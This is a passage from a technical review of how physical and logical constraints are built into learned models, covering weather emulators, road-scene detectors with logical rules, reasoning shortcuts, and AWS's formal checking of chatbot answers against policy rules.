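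This happened because the training loss measured only the corrected rainfall. If the network halves its rainfall everywhere, the correction factor r doubles and the corrected forecast stays the same, so the loss does not penalise the error. Chapman and colleagues fixed this by calculating the loss before the correction and adding a penalty on (r − 1)². The average correction fell from 24 per cent to below 1 per cent within one pass. In a shorter experiment, either change was enough on its own.

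They did not show that the corrected forecasts had become worse, or claim that ACE2 has the same fault. But the fault could not be seen in ACE2's published results, which leave out the uncorrected rainfall and the size of the correction. Engineers who use a corrector therefore need to record the size of its corrections, because a balanced budget after correction is no longer evidence about the network.

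Zhang and colleagues tested this dependence in ACE2 by switching the corrector off during forecasts. After one day, networks trained with the corrector made rainfall errors 60 per cent larger than networks trained without it. The researchers had expected this gap to widen with time, but after 10 days the networks trained with the corrector had rainfall errors 13 per cent smaller and temperature errors 12 per cent larger.

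Adding a correction only after training can also make a model less accurate. A later version of ACE2 was trained without an energy correction, and switching one on afterwards raised its 30-day rainfall error by 7 to 10 per cent.

### Output limits in an operational forecast

Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The AIFS developers built in limits on individual quantities but not conservation of mass or energy. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) expect violations of these conservation laws to be small compared with other errors over 10 days, but they have not measured the violations.

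The limits are hard constraints in the network's last layer, where a ReLU turns negative rainfall into zero. For convective rain, which comes from rising warm air, the network predicts a fraction between 0 and 1, and the layer multiplies it by the total rainfall, so the convective part can never exceed the total. An earlier version of the paper, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), lists similar limits for humidity, runoff, soil moisture, snowfall and cloud cover. These limits still allow some contradictory forecasts, such as an overcast sky with no low, medium or high cloud, because they only prevent the cloud cover at each level from exceeding the total.

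The rainfall limit also made the forecasts more accurate. Without it, the network has to output exactly zero wherever the weather is dry. If it predicts −0.2 mm for a dry place, training treats this as an ordinary underprediction and pushes the prediction up. Because real rainfall is never negative, these corrections move predictions for dry places slightly above zero on average, and the model forecasts drizzle that does not fall. With ReLU in place during training, any negative output for a dry place counts as a correct forecast of no rain. In one five-day forecast, about 30 per cent of grid points were dry with the limit and 10 per cent without it.

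Moldovan and colleagues scored AIFS on two forecasts a day throughout 2023, a year after its training data ended. It predicted rainfall about a day further ahead than its predecessor and the IFS could with similar accuracy. For example, its four-day forecast was roughly as good as their three-day forecasts. When the researchers retrained it without the rainfall limit, it did about as well as its predecessor.

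AIFS forecasts of pressure patterns and temperatures higher in the atmosphere were as accurate as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later. Most of AIFS's improvement over its predecessor on these variables came from more training data, since a version trained on less data scored about the same as the predecessor. The limits guarantee that rainfall is never negative, but they do not explain most of the model's skill.

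They also do little to improve forecasts of heavy rain. AIFS forecast more than 10 mm a day too rarely, and it scored lower than the IFS for such rain. Moldovan and colleagues describe two successes with extreme weather in early 2025. AIFS predicted a record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast 10 days ahead, earlier than the IFS, and both models forecast more than 300 mm of rain in a day in Queensland. These events were selected, so the scores for the whole of 2023 are better evidence of how AIFS handles heavy rain.

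### Consistent forecasts that are wrong

A forecast can obey every conservation law and still describe weather that never happens. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20 mm for each town. It has the right total amount of water and no negative rain, but it is wrong for both towns whichever one the storm hits. A water budget involves only addition and subtraction, so the average of two forecasts that satisfy it also satisfies it. Enforcing conservation therefore does not prevent this smoothing, which Moldovan and colleagues give as one likely reason for the missing heavy rain.

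A clearer failure appeared in live use, when the first operational version of AIFS forecast rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls this error "Rain Pox" in its slides. It recurred at the same sites, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. According to ECMWF's list of known issues, the false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

The network had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. The IFS supplies the starting conditions for AIFS, and the fault appeared after an IFS update changed the soil moisture. The false rain was positive, so it broke none of the output limits. A global water correction like ACE2's would not have removed it either. The correction would have reduced rainfall slightly everywhere to restore the balance, making correct forecasts elsewhere too dry.

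ECMWF retrained the model with soil moisture given a hundredth of its previous weight in the loss. ECMWF (2025) reported that this version, 1.1, removed the false rain when it went live in summer 2025. Version 2 followed in May 2026.

### Other climates

The 2023 scores show that a built-in limit can improve forecasts of new weather in a familiar climate. A much warmer climate is a harder test because it contains conditions that are not in the training data.

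*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) tests how rainfall and evaporation in ACE respond in the short term to quadrupled carbon dioxide. The researchers built two versions of the original design that conserve dry air and moisture exactly. One balances the water budget by rescaling rainfall, and the other by rescaling evaporation. The constraints were not enough to produce the correct response, and the version that rescales evaporation got the sign wrong. The budget requires rainfall and evaporation to match, apart from changes in storage, but it does not determine whether both should rise or fall.

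Beucler and colleagues had already warned that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions for the tropics in a warmer climate. They contrast this with studies of simple, idealised flows, where physical constraints did improve generalisation. According to *ACE2*, a model trained on the last 80 years is likewise not expected to respond reliably to strong climate change.

Its developers responded with more varied training data. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version with a simple ocean, trained on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, and tests it mainly on concentrations absent from that training data. The review of AI weather and climate models says more generally that an emulator's training data must cover the combinations of conditions in which people intend to use it.

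ACE2 balances the water in the atmosphere, but its guarantee does not cover the river water that enters the ocean. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) coupled ACE2 to a full ocean model and took river runoff from historical averages. This runoff did not match the freshwater from ACE2, so the researchers had to add a separate correction for the water entering the ocean.

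## Road-scene recognition under logical rules

Rules such as "a traffic light cannot be both red and green" are logical rather than numerical, and engineers can build them into a network as soft or hard constraints. Contradictory labels are harder to repair than an imbalance in ACE2's water budget, which the model can correct by rescaling rainfall everywhere. If a driving system's detector reports both colors, dropping either label removes the contradiction, but dropping the wrong one can leave the system reporting a red light as green.

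### 243 rules for driving videos

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 such rules to an existing set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes in each frame mark road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels: 10 for the type of agent, such as pedestrian or bus, 19 for the agent's action and 12 for its location. A traffic light's colour counts as an action.

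Most of the rules (214) forbid two labels from appearing together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the examples that a motorbike cannot be a bus and a traffic light cannot turn left. Another 27 rules have the form "if this, then one of those". For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two rules require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Of the 2⁴¹ possible combinations of labels, the rules permit 4,985,868, or about one in 440,000.

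Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every annotated box satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because annotation errors made some boxes violate it. A model's predictions can therefore satisfy all 243 rules and still be impossible.

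The researchers then trained six existing video detectors on the labels alone. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the labels that score above a threshold. More than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule even at the most favourable threshold, 0.1, and 99 per cent did at 0.9.

Most predictions broke about two rules. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location, so many of these violations may come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. But at a threshold of 0.5, each of the six detectors also labeled at least one traffic light as both red and green. One of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than the least accurate one.

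### Penalties and corrections

A penalty in the training loss needs a number for how badly a set of scores breaks a rule. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, offers several formulas. If r and g are the scores for red and green, the penalty for breaking "not both" can be

- r · g (product),
- min(r, g) (Gödel), or
- max(0, r + g − 1) (Łukasiewicz).

For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, these penalties are 0.48, 0.6 and 0.4. The Łukasiewicz penalty is zero whenever the scores add up to 1 or less, so a detector can give both colours a score of 0.5 without being penalised.

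Giunchiglia and colleagues tried all three penalties with each detector. They measured accuracy by frame mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled boxes with fewer false alarms. At least one penalty improved accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons (six detectors, each with a looser and a stricter test of box position). The gains were below 1.5 points, and each figure came from the best of three penalty weights, so chance may explain some of the smaller gains. None of the penalties significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

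To guarantee consistency, the researchers passed each prediction to a solver, which finds the label changes that satisfy every rule with the lowest total penalty. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but with these 243 rules the solver took about a millisecond at most.

The method of choosing corrections affected accuracy. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate. When a detector reports red and green together, dropping either label counts as one change, so this method does not favor keeping the more believable one. When the researchers instead penalized changes more heavily for labels that the detector usually gets right and scores with confidence, accuracy never fell.

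The table shows the results for RCGRU, the detector that gave the best results overall, on the looser test of box position.

| Version | Accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.78 | At least 92 per cent |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Weighted correction | 30.78 | None |
| Penalty and correction | 31.81 | None |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, but only the correction guarantees that predictions satisfy the rules. Even the best version scores about 32 out of 100, so a prediction that satisfies every rule can easily be wrong.

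### Layers that always obey the rules

A solver that runs after training cannot influence what the network learns. Two kinds of output layer enforce the rules during training as well.

Suppose every bus is a vehicle, and a network gives a box a score of 0.8 for "bus" and 0.3 for "vehicle". A coherent-by-construction network (CCN) raises the vehicle score to the larger of the two, 0.8. Whatever the threshold, the network can no longer report a bus without also reporting a vehicle. If a rule has several conditions, the CCN uses the smallest of their scores. For example, suppose the rule is that anything crossing that is not a pedestrian must be a cyclist. With scores of 0.9 for crossing, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist, the CCN raises the cyclist score to min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

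The max rule is fast, but it always takes the condition's score as correct. If the 0.8 for "bus" was wrong, the layer adds a second error. The original CCN also needs at least one positive label in each rule, so it cannot enforce the 214 ROAD-R rules that only forbid a pair of labels. A later version, CCN+, accepts more general rules and corrects one label at a time.

The other kind of layer treats the scores as probabilities and conditions them on the rule. It sets the probability of the forbidden combination of labels to zero and divides the probabilities of the other three by their sum, which is 0.44 if the two labels are independent.

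| Bus | Vehicle | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Yes | No | 0.56 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| No | No | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The probability of a bus is now 0.55 and that of a vehicle 0.68. The low score for "vehicle" has lowered the probability of a bus, which would not happen under the max rule.

The layer must output the most probable permitted combination, because thresholding each label separately could still break a rule. If a box must be one of three agents and each has a probability of one third, none passes a threshold of 0.5.

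Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, give the general form:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here x is the input and y is a combination of labels. The network supplies q, the probabilities before the rules apply. The factor c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the total probability of the permitted combinations. The labels in q don't have to be independent, so the network can learn which ones tend to occur together.

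Their tests did not use driving data. In one, a network predicted the lowest-cost route across a 12 × 12 map from the computer game *Warcraft II*. Without constraints, 57 per cent of its answers were connected routes and 55 per cent matched the correct route exactly. A penalty on the probability of breaking the rules raised these figures to 61 and 59 per cent. With the layer, all the routes were connected and 78 per cent were correct. The layer was slightly less accurate on individual map squares (96.3 per cent, compared with 97.7), partly because a route can cost almost the same as the correct one but pass through many different squares, each of which counts as an error.

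Ahmed and colleagues also compared their probabilistic layer with a max-rule network on 12 classification tasks in which each category belongs to a broader one. Both always obeyed the hierarchy. The probabilistic layer predicted the complete set of labels correctly more often on 11 tasks and about equally often on the other.

#### The cost of compiling the rules

Summing over every permitted combination is infeasible for large rule sets, so the probabilistic layer first compiles the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the bus rule, the circuit splits on whether the box contains a bus. If it does, it must also contain a vehicle, which contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If it does not, "vehicle" can be true or false, which contributes 0.2. The sum is again 0.44, from two branches instead of four rows. Larger circuits save far more by storing repeated parts once, as the decision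 diagrams for the ACAS Xu tables do.

Computing Z takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of the rule circuit and the circuit for q. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022), the rule circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rules in the worst case. Its size depends on how much structure the rules share. Ahmed and colleagues put its size at 10¹⁰ for the Warcraft routes.

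Engineers can compile the rules once and reuse the result until the rules change. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compiles an ontology, a formal description of categories and their relationships, into a circuit and uses it for both a training penalty and a probabilistic layer.

#### When a layer is worth having

*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compared several methods on artificial tasks with random rules. With two rules per label, an ordinary network broke the rules in about 10 per cent of its predictions. CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.0 per cent, within the margin of error, while a solver that changed as few labels as possible raised it by 3.9 per cent. With four rules per label, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.6 per cent, while the solver raised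 it by the same amount.

Changing the fewest labels had made the ROAD-R detectors worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the artificial generator can use the same repair to make its training data obey the rules, which would favour the solver. ROAD-R also used a different accuracy measure, which depends on how a detector ranks its scores.

The most accurate method had no access to the rules. It predicted the labels one at a time, using the earlier labels to predict each new one, and learned from the data which combinations occur. With two rules per label, it improved accuracy by 7.5 per cent and broke the rules in only 1.1 per cent of predictions. This result is a serious objection to using constraint layers to improve accuracy. The method does not replace them where every output must obey the rules, and for those cases Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding a solver to the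 sequential network.

Explicit rules helped most when data were scarce. The solver improved accuracy by 5.3 per cent with 80 training examples and by 1.7 per cent with 16,000.

### Rules about positions

A driving system also needs rules about continuous quantities. For example, a pedestrian's predicted position cannot be inside a building. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extended the probabilistic approach to such rules. Its layer, PAL, accepts any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The permitted area can therefore have holes and separate parts, unlike the convex sets that most projection layers for grid dispatch require.

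As before, the layer removes the forbidden outcomes and rescales the rest. The total used for rescaling is now an integral over the permitted area, and computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. An ordinary solver would have to repeat this computation for every input.

PAL avoids the repetition by describing the probabilities with a polynomial. Suppose a position y must lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, with an obstacle in between, and the network outputs the coefficients in λ₀ + λ₁y. Over the permitted intervals, the constant 1 integrates to 2 and y integrates to 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. The total is therefore always

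2λ₀ + 3λ₁.

The numbers 2 and 3 depend only on the rules, so PAL computes them once before training and then only inserts the network's coefficients for each new image. In practice, PAL uses sums of squared polynomials so that no probability can be negative. In two or more dimensions, it divides the permitted area into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and integrates over each one exactly. The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces, the degree of the polynomial and the number of dimensions.

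Kurscheidt and colleagues applied PAL to recorded movements from the Stanford Drone Dataset, after marking buildings and other obstacles on the maps by hand. PAL gives zero probability to every marked area, while an unconstrained model gave some probability to places where nobody could walk. The guarantee covers only obstacles marked on the map, so PAL could still predict that a pedestrian will walk through an unmarked parked van.

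Compilation can also be a bottleneck for rules about numbers. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested another layer of this type, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which corrects outputs instead of rescaling probabilities. Adding it made predictions less accurate, and its compilation step timed out when there were more than two rules per output. Using a solver to move each output to the nearest permitted point improved accuracy in every setting.

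### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The ROAD-R annotators marked every red light, so the detectors learned the concept "red light" from labeled examples. Because such labels are expensive, many neuro-symbolic models are trained only on a final answer, such as whether the car should stop. In these models, a network turns the image into concepts and fixed rules turn the concepts into the answer, but there are no labels for checking the concepts.

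*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains how recognition under logical rules can go wrong, using the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". A network that reports every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light still always gives the right answer. This error is called a reasoning shortcut, and it can't be detected from the rules or from the accuracy of the answers.

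The error matters when the rule changes. For example, a new rule might let an emergency vehicle pass a red light if no pedestrian is present. The table compares the correct action with that of a network that has swapped the concepts.

| Scene | Ordinary rule: correct / swapped | Emergency rule: correct / swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go / go | Go / go |
| Red light only | Stop / stop | Go / stop |
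| Pedestrian only | Stop / stop | Stop / go |
| Both | Stop / stop | Stop / stop |

Under the emergency rule, the vehicle waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, state the general condition. Let β be the rule that turns a combination of concepts c into an answer, and let α be a relabelling that replaces each combination with another. The relabelling is a shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

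β(α(c)) = β(c) for every true combination c that can occur.

The ordinary stopping rule permits many shortcuts besides the swap. Three of the four combinations in the table lead to "stop", and for each of them a network can report any of the three and still answer correctly. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings with perfect answers, of which 26 are shortcuts and one is the correct labelling. In one shortcut, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian whenever the car has to stop, so it never reports a pedestrian.

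#### Shortcuts in trained networks

This confusion also occurs in practice. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier driving experiments in which models with built-in traffic laws could confuse pedestrians with red lights and then made poor decisions in unfamiliar situations. A common test for this is BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images. In the simplified form that Marconato and colleagues describe, the model uses three concepts (green lights, red lights and pedestrians) to decide whether the vehicle may proceed.

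In a simpler experiment, van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks on pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, labelled only by whether the two digits differed. Swapping the two values throughout gives the same answers, so training can easily produce either reading. All 20 networks solved the task, but 11 of them read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

#### Checking the rules in advance

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training a model, because the condition depends on the rules and the possible scenes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for every reading of the concepts that satisfies a set of rules. If it finds only the intended reading, the rules fix the meaning of the concepts.

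The paper's example has four images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require the outer two digits to add up to 3, and the inner two to do the same. If each digit appears once, eight readings of the images satisfy both rules. Labelling the second image as 1 means the third must be 2, but the outer two digits can still be in either order. That leaves two readings, although the paper gives four.

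If the rules still hold after two concepts are swapped, there is a shortcut. This test is quick, but even when run on every pair, it can miss shortcuts that rotate three or more concepts. Takemura and colleagues prove that the full check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every rule set. Finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard. Their repair algorithm adds rules one at a time until only the intended reading is left, but it may add more than necessary.

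### Remedies and their costs

**Concept labels.** According to van Krieken and colleagues, the most reliable remedy for shortcuts is to label the concepts themselves. Training on answers avoids this work, which grows with the number of objects and relationships in a scene. For this reason, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, train concepts such as "fragile" and "near the table edge" mainly from labels that record whether a robot's surroundings satisfy a safety rule. This reduces labelling, but shortcuts can then arise.

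A few labelled images can greatly improve recognition of a concept when its examples look alike. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) used one labelled image per concept, plus altered copies of it, and compared each new image with these examples. In a task that labels each pair of digits only with their sum, the network read 96 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 27 per cent for an earlier method without labelled examples. In a task with small Sudoku boards, the figures were 99 and 32 per cent. Pedestrians vary more than handwritten digits, so a driving system would probably need more than one example of each concept.

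Training on a second task whose rule uses the same concepts can rule out shortcuts. If the training data also contain the correct actions under the emergency rule, the network has to distinguish "red light only" from "pedestrian only", because under that rule the first means go and the second means stop. Three of the 26 shortcuts remain. In all three, the network recognises pedestrians correctly and is wrong about whether the light is red only when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the action under either rule. This approach requires enough emergency scenes with known correct actions, and a third rule could make the remaining errors matter.

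BEARS, an ensemble method from 2024, is designed for cases where the data may not determine what the concepts mean. It trains several networks to learn different relabellings of the concepts and averages their outputs. If half the networks report a pedestrian and half a red light, the average shows that the concept is uncertain, and the car can slow down or hand over control to a person. BEARS does not find the correct meaning, and engineers have to train and run several networks.

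A single network can represent uncertainty about which concepts are present only if it doesn't treat them as independent. Suppose a scene contains either a red light or a pedestrian, and the data cannot settle which. The network should give each alternative a probability of 0.5. If it treats the two as independent, those probabilities also imply a 0.25 probability that neither is present, so the probability that the car must stop falls from 1 to 0.75. Training therefore pushes the network to assign a high probability to one alternative, which may be the wrong one.

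van Krieken and colleagues prove that this happens in all but extremely rare cases. In the digit experiment, they replaced the separate outputs for each digit with one output for each of the four possible pairs. They also used a loss that spreads probability evenly over all the pairs that fit the answer. The new network solved the task and, when the digits differed, gave both orders a probability of one half. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept, however, so a driving system would need a compact representation such as the circuits that Ahmed and colleagues use.

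These remedies assume that the rules are fixed. Some models learn the rules as well as the concepts, so errors in the two can cancel out. In one example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can get every training example right by labeling odd digits 1 and even digits 0, then subtracting the second label from the first, but this method fails on the missing pairs. In their experiments, models trained with common remedies often failed to learn the intended concepts and rules.

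### What a proof about concepts covers

Suppose engineers prove that an emergency vehicle always stops for pedestrians. The verifier has no definition of a pedestrian except the network's output, so it proves only that, for every image in the input domain, the vehicle stops if the network reports a pedestrian. This proof is still correct if the network has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light, but the vehicle can then drive at a real pedestrian because the network reports a red light. Marconato and colleagues and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that shortcuts undermine this kind of verification.

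The proof also assumes that the concepts the network passes to the rules match what is in the scene. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) calls this property symbol correctness. A verifier cannot prove it in the usual way, because no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian.

Engineers can measure symbol correctness on labelled images and combine the result with the proof. If the network recognises at least 99 per cent of pedestrians, and the vehicle provably stops whenever the network reports one, the vehicle stops for at least 99 per cent of pedestrians. This guarantee is statistical and, as in conformal prediction, holds only if future scenes resemble the test images. The test images also need concept labels, even if the network was trained without any.

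## Language-model answers checked against formalised rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a policy document that a company uploads, such as its refund terms. Like the neuro-symbolic driving models, the service combines learned models with fixed rules, but it works on text.

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the method and measure its errors in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work at AWS, so these are the company's own results.

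### From a document to a verdict

The service splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and logical rules. Different passages may describe the same fact in different words, so the service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

People can review the rules before using them, although the service does not require it. The service uses templates to show each rule in "if … then …" English, so that no language model can distort it at this stage. It also flags contradictory rules and generates test cases.

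When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the conversation into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim (what the answer asserts). A satisfiability solver then checks them against the rules.

| Result | What the solver has established |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises force the claim to be true |
| Invalid | The rules and premises force the claim to be false |
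| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |

A claim is valid if the solver proves that no case satisfies the rules and premises but makes the claim false. Three further results mean that the service has no usable translation, because the models translated the text differently, the text did not fit the variables or the text was too long.

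The solver is most useful when the rules have a consequence that is easy to overlook. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. Admission with the senior discount costs $35.75, so the chatbot answers that the senior cannot afford it. But the park also sells cheap credits, which reduce the senior discount but lower the total to $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it.

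### A leave policy with a twelve-month rule

Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees with at least twelve months' service, and to nobody else. The rule is

eligible if and only if (full-time and months ≥ 12).

In each case below, the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible.

| What the employee writes | Result |
|---|---|
| "I'm full-time and have been here 18 months." | Valid |
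| "I'm full-time and have been here 8 months." | Invalid |
| "I've been here 18 months." | Satisfiable |
| "I'm full-time and joined a year ago, but took two months off." | Translation ambiguous, if the models disagree |

In the third case, the solver returns two scenarios, one with a full-time employee who qualifies and one with a part-time employee who does not. The chatbot can then ask about working hours. In the fourth case, one model might translate the length of service as 12 months and another as 10, and the policy may not make clear which is right.

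An error in the drafted rule causes wrong verdicts even when the solver works correctly. If the rule requires more than 12 months but the policy requires at least 12, the service approves a chatbot's answer that turns away an employee with exactly 12 months.

A subtler error is to write the rule in only one direction. AWS's product documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible, which leaves open whether anyone else is. For an employee with eight months' service, both "yes" and "no" are therefore satisfiable, so the checker cannot approve the right answer or prove the wrong one invalid. The page also warns against asserting eligibility without any condition, because "yes" would then be valid even at eight months.

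### Where the guarantee ends

According to the documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation "may contain errors". A "valid" verdict is therefore reliable only if the rules match the policy and the translation matches the conversation, and language models produce both the rules and the translation.

The verdict also covers only what the models translated. In an example from the documentation, a student says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". But it will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, and the company's software has to act on that warning.

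To catch translation errors, the service has three language models translate each conversation independently. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so "at least 12 months" and "not less than 12 months" count as the same. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict. This removes many random errors, but an error that all three models make still goes undetected.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test translations another way. They translate a legal rule into logic, translate the result back into English and then into logic again, and check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They describe agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful, but it is not proof. If the first translation of the leave rule drops "full-time", an accurate translation back into English will drop it too, and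 the two formulas will agree.

### What the "99 per cent" measures

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents, using rules that nobody had reviewed. The test included 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by removing a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory conditions. They ran each answer through the service three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

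| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% |
| All three translations agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Language-model judges, three unanimous votes | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% |

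For a verifier, soundness is a guarantee, but An and colleagues use the word for a statistic:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose the first measure because companies running chatbots want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval.

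Of the 179 approved answers, 10 were wrong, so someone reading an approved answer had about a one in 18 chance of seeing a wrong one. The rate is this high partly because a third of the test answers were wrong. For a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same error rates in checking would make about one approval in 160 wrong. However, An and colleagues caution that real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch than the artificial ones used in the test.

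The service did not approve 85 per cent of the correct answers. Requiring three translations to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals compared with a single translation, but it also withheld approval from 148 correct answers, almost nine for each error avoided. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), by outside researchers, concludes from an earlier version of the results that a business may have to reject many valid answers at first or hold them for human review.

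The table also suggests that logic alone adds little selectivity. When the service used one translation, about 8 per cent of its approvals were wrong, the same as for three unanimous language-model judges. It did better only when it also required its translations to agree. However, its verdicts identify the rules that support them, so a person can check the reasoning.

AWS promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its launch post, as quoted in tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025). The strictest setting had an accuracy of 42.4 per cent in the usual sense, the share of answers classified correctly, because withholding a correct answer counts as an error. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, applies the 99 per cent figure to "unambiguous translations".

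#### A small outside test

tecRacer, a consultancy, tried the service with a fictional insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures. Its policy covers at most 50 zombies per incident. When a customer planned to keep 51, the service confirmed in one run that basic insurance did not cover them. In another, it found the translation ambiguous. tecRacer describes the two inputs as identical, but the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held").

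In another question, a customer kept five vampires and ten zombies together, and the chatbot answered that this was covered. The service returned "satisfiable", although the policy summary limits a household to four vampires and forbids keeping them with zombies. It neither approved the wrong answer nor recognised the contradiction. There were too few questions to establish an error rate.

#### Reviewing the rules and revising the answers

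An and colleagues also had people revise the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. One passage rules out refunds for passengers who did not take a flight that operated, but a later one allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The model had drafted both as rules without exceptions, so a question about denied boarding returned "impossible". Only someone with authority over the policy could settle other points, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

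Before the review, the service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. Afterwards, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. The improvement is encouraging, but the reviewers had used about two-thirds of the tests while revising the rules. Eighteen wrong answers are also too few to establish a low error rate, because a checker that approved one in ten wrong answers would still reject all 18 about 15 per cent of the time.

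Feeding the solver's explanation back to the chatbot can recover some of the withheld answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In a separate test with 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents, the service approved one answer after up to ten revisions, while language-model judges approved between 9 and 14.

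#### Rules that need judgement

Logic helps most when a policy depends on measurable facts. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had language models extract the facts of a case and a solver apply the rules. Three large models reached 94 to 100 per cent accuracy on airline baggage fees this way, but none exceeded 38 per cent when reading the policy and answering directly.

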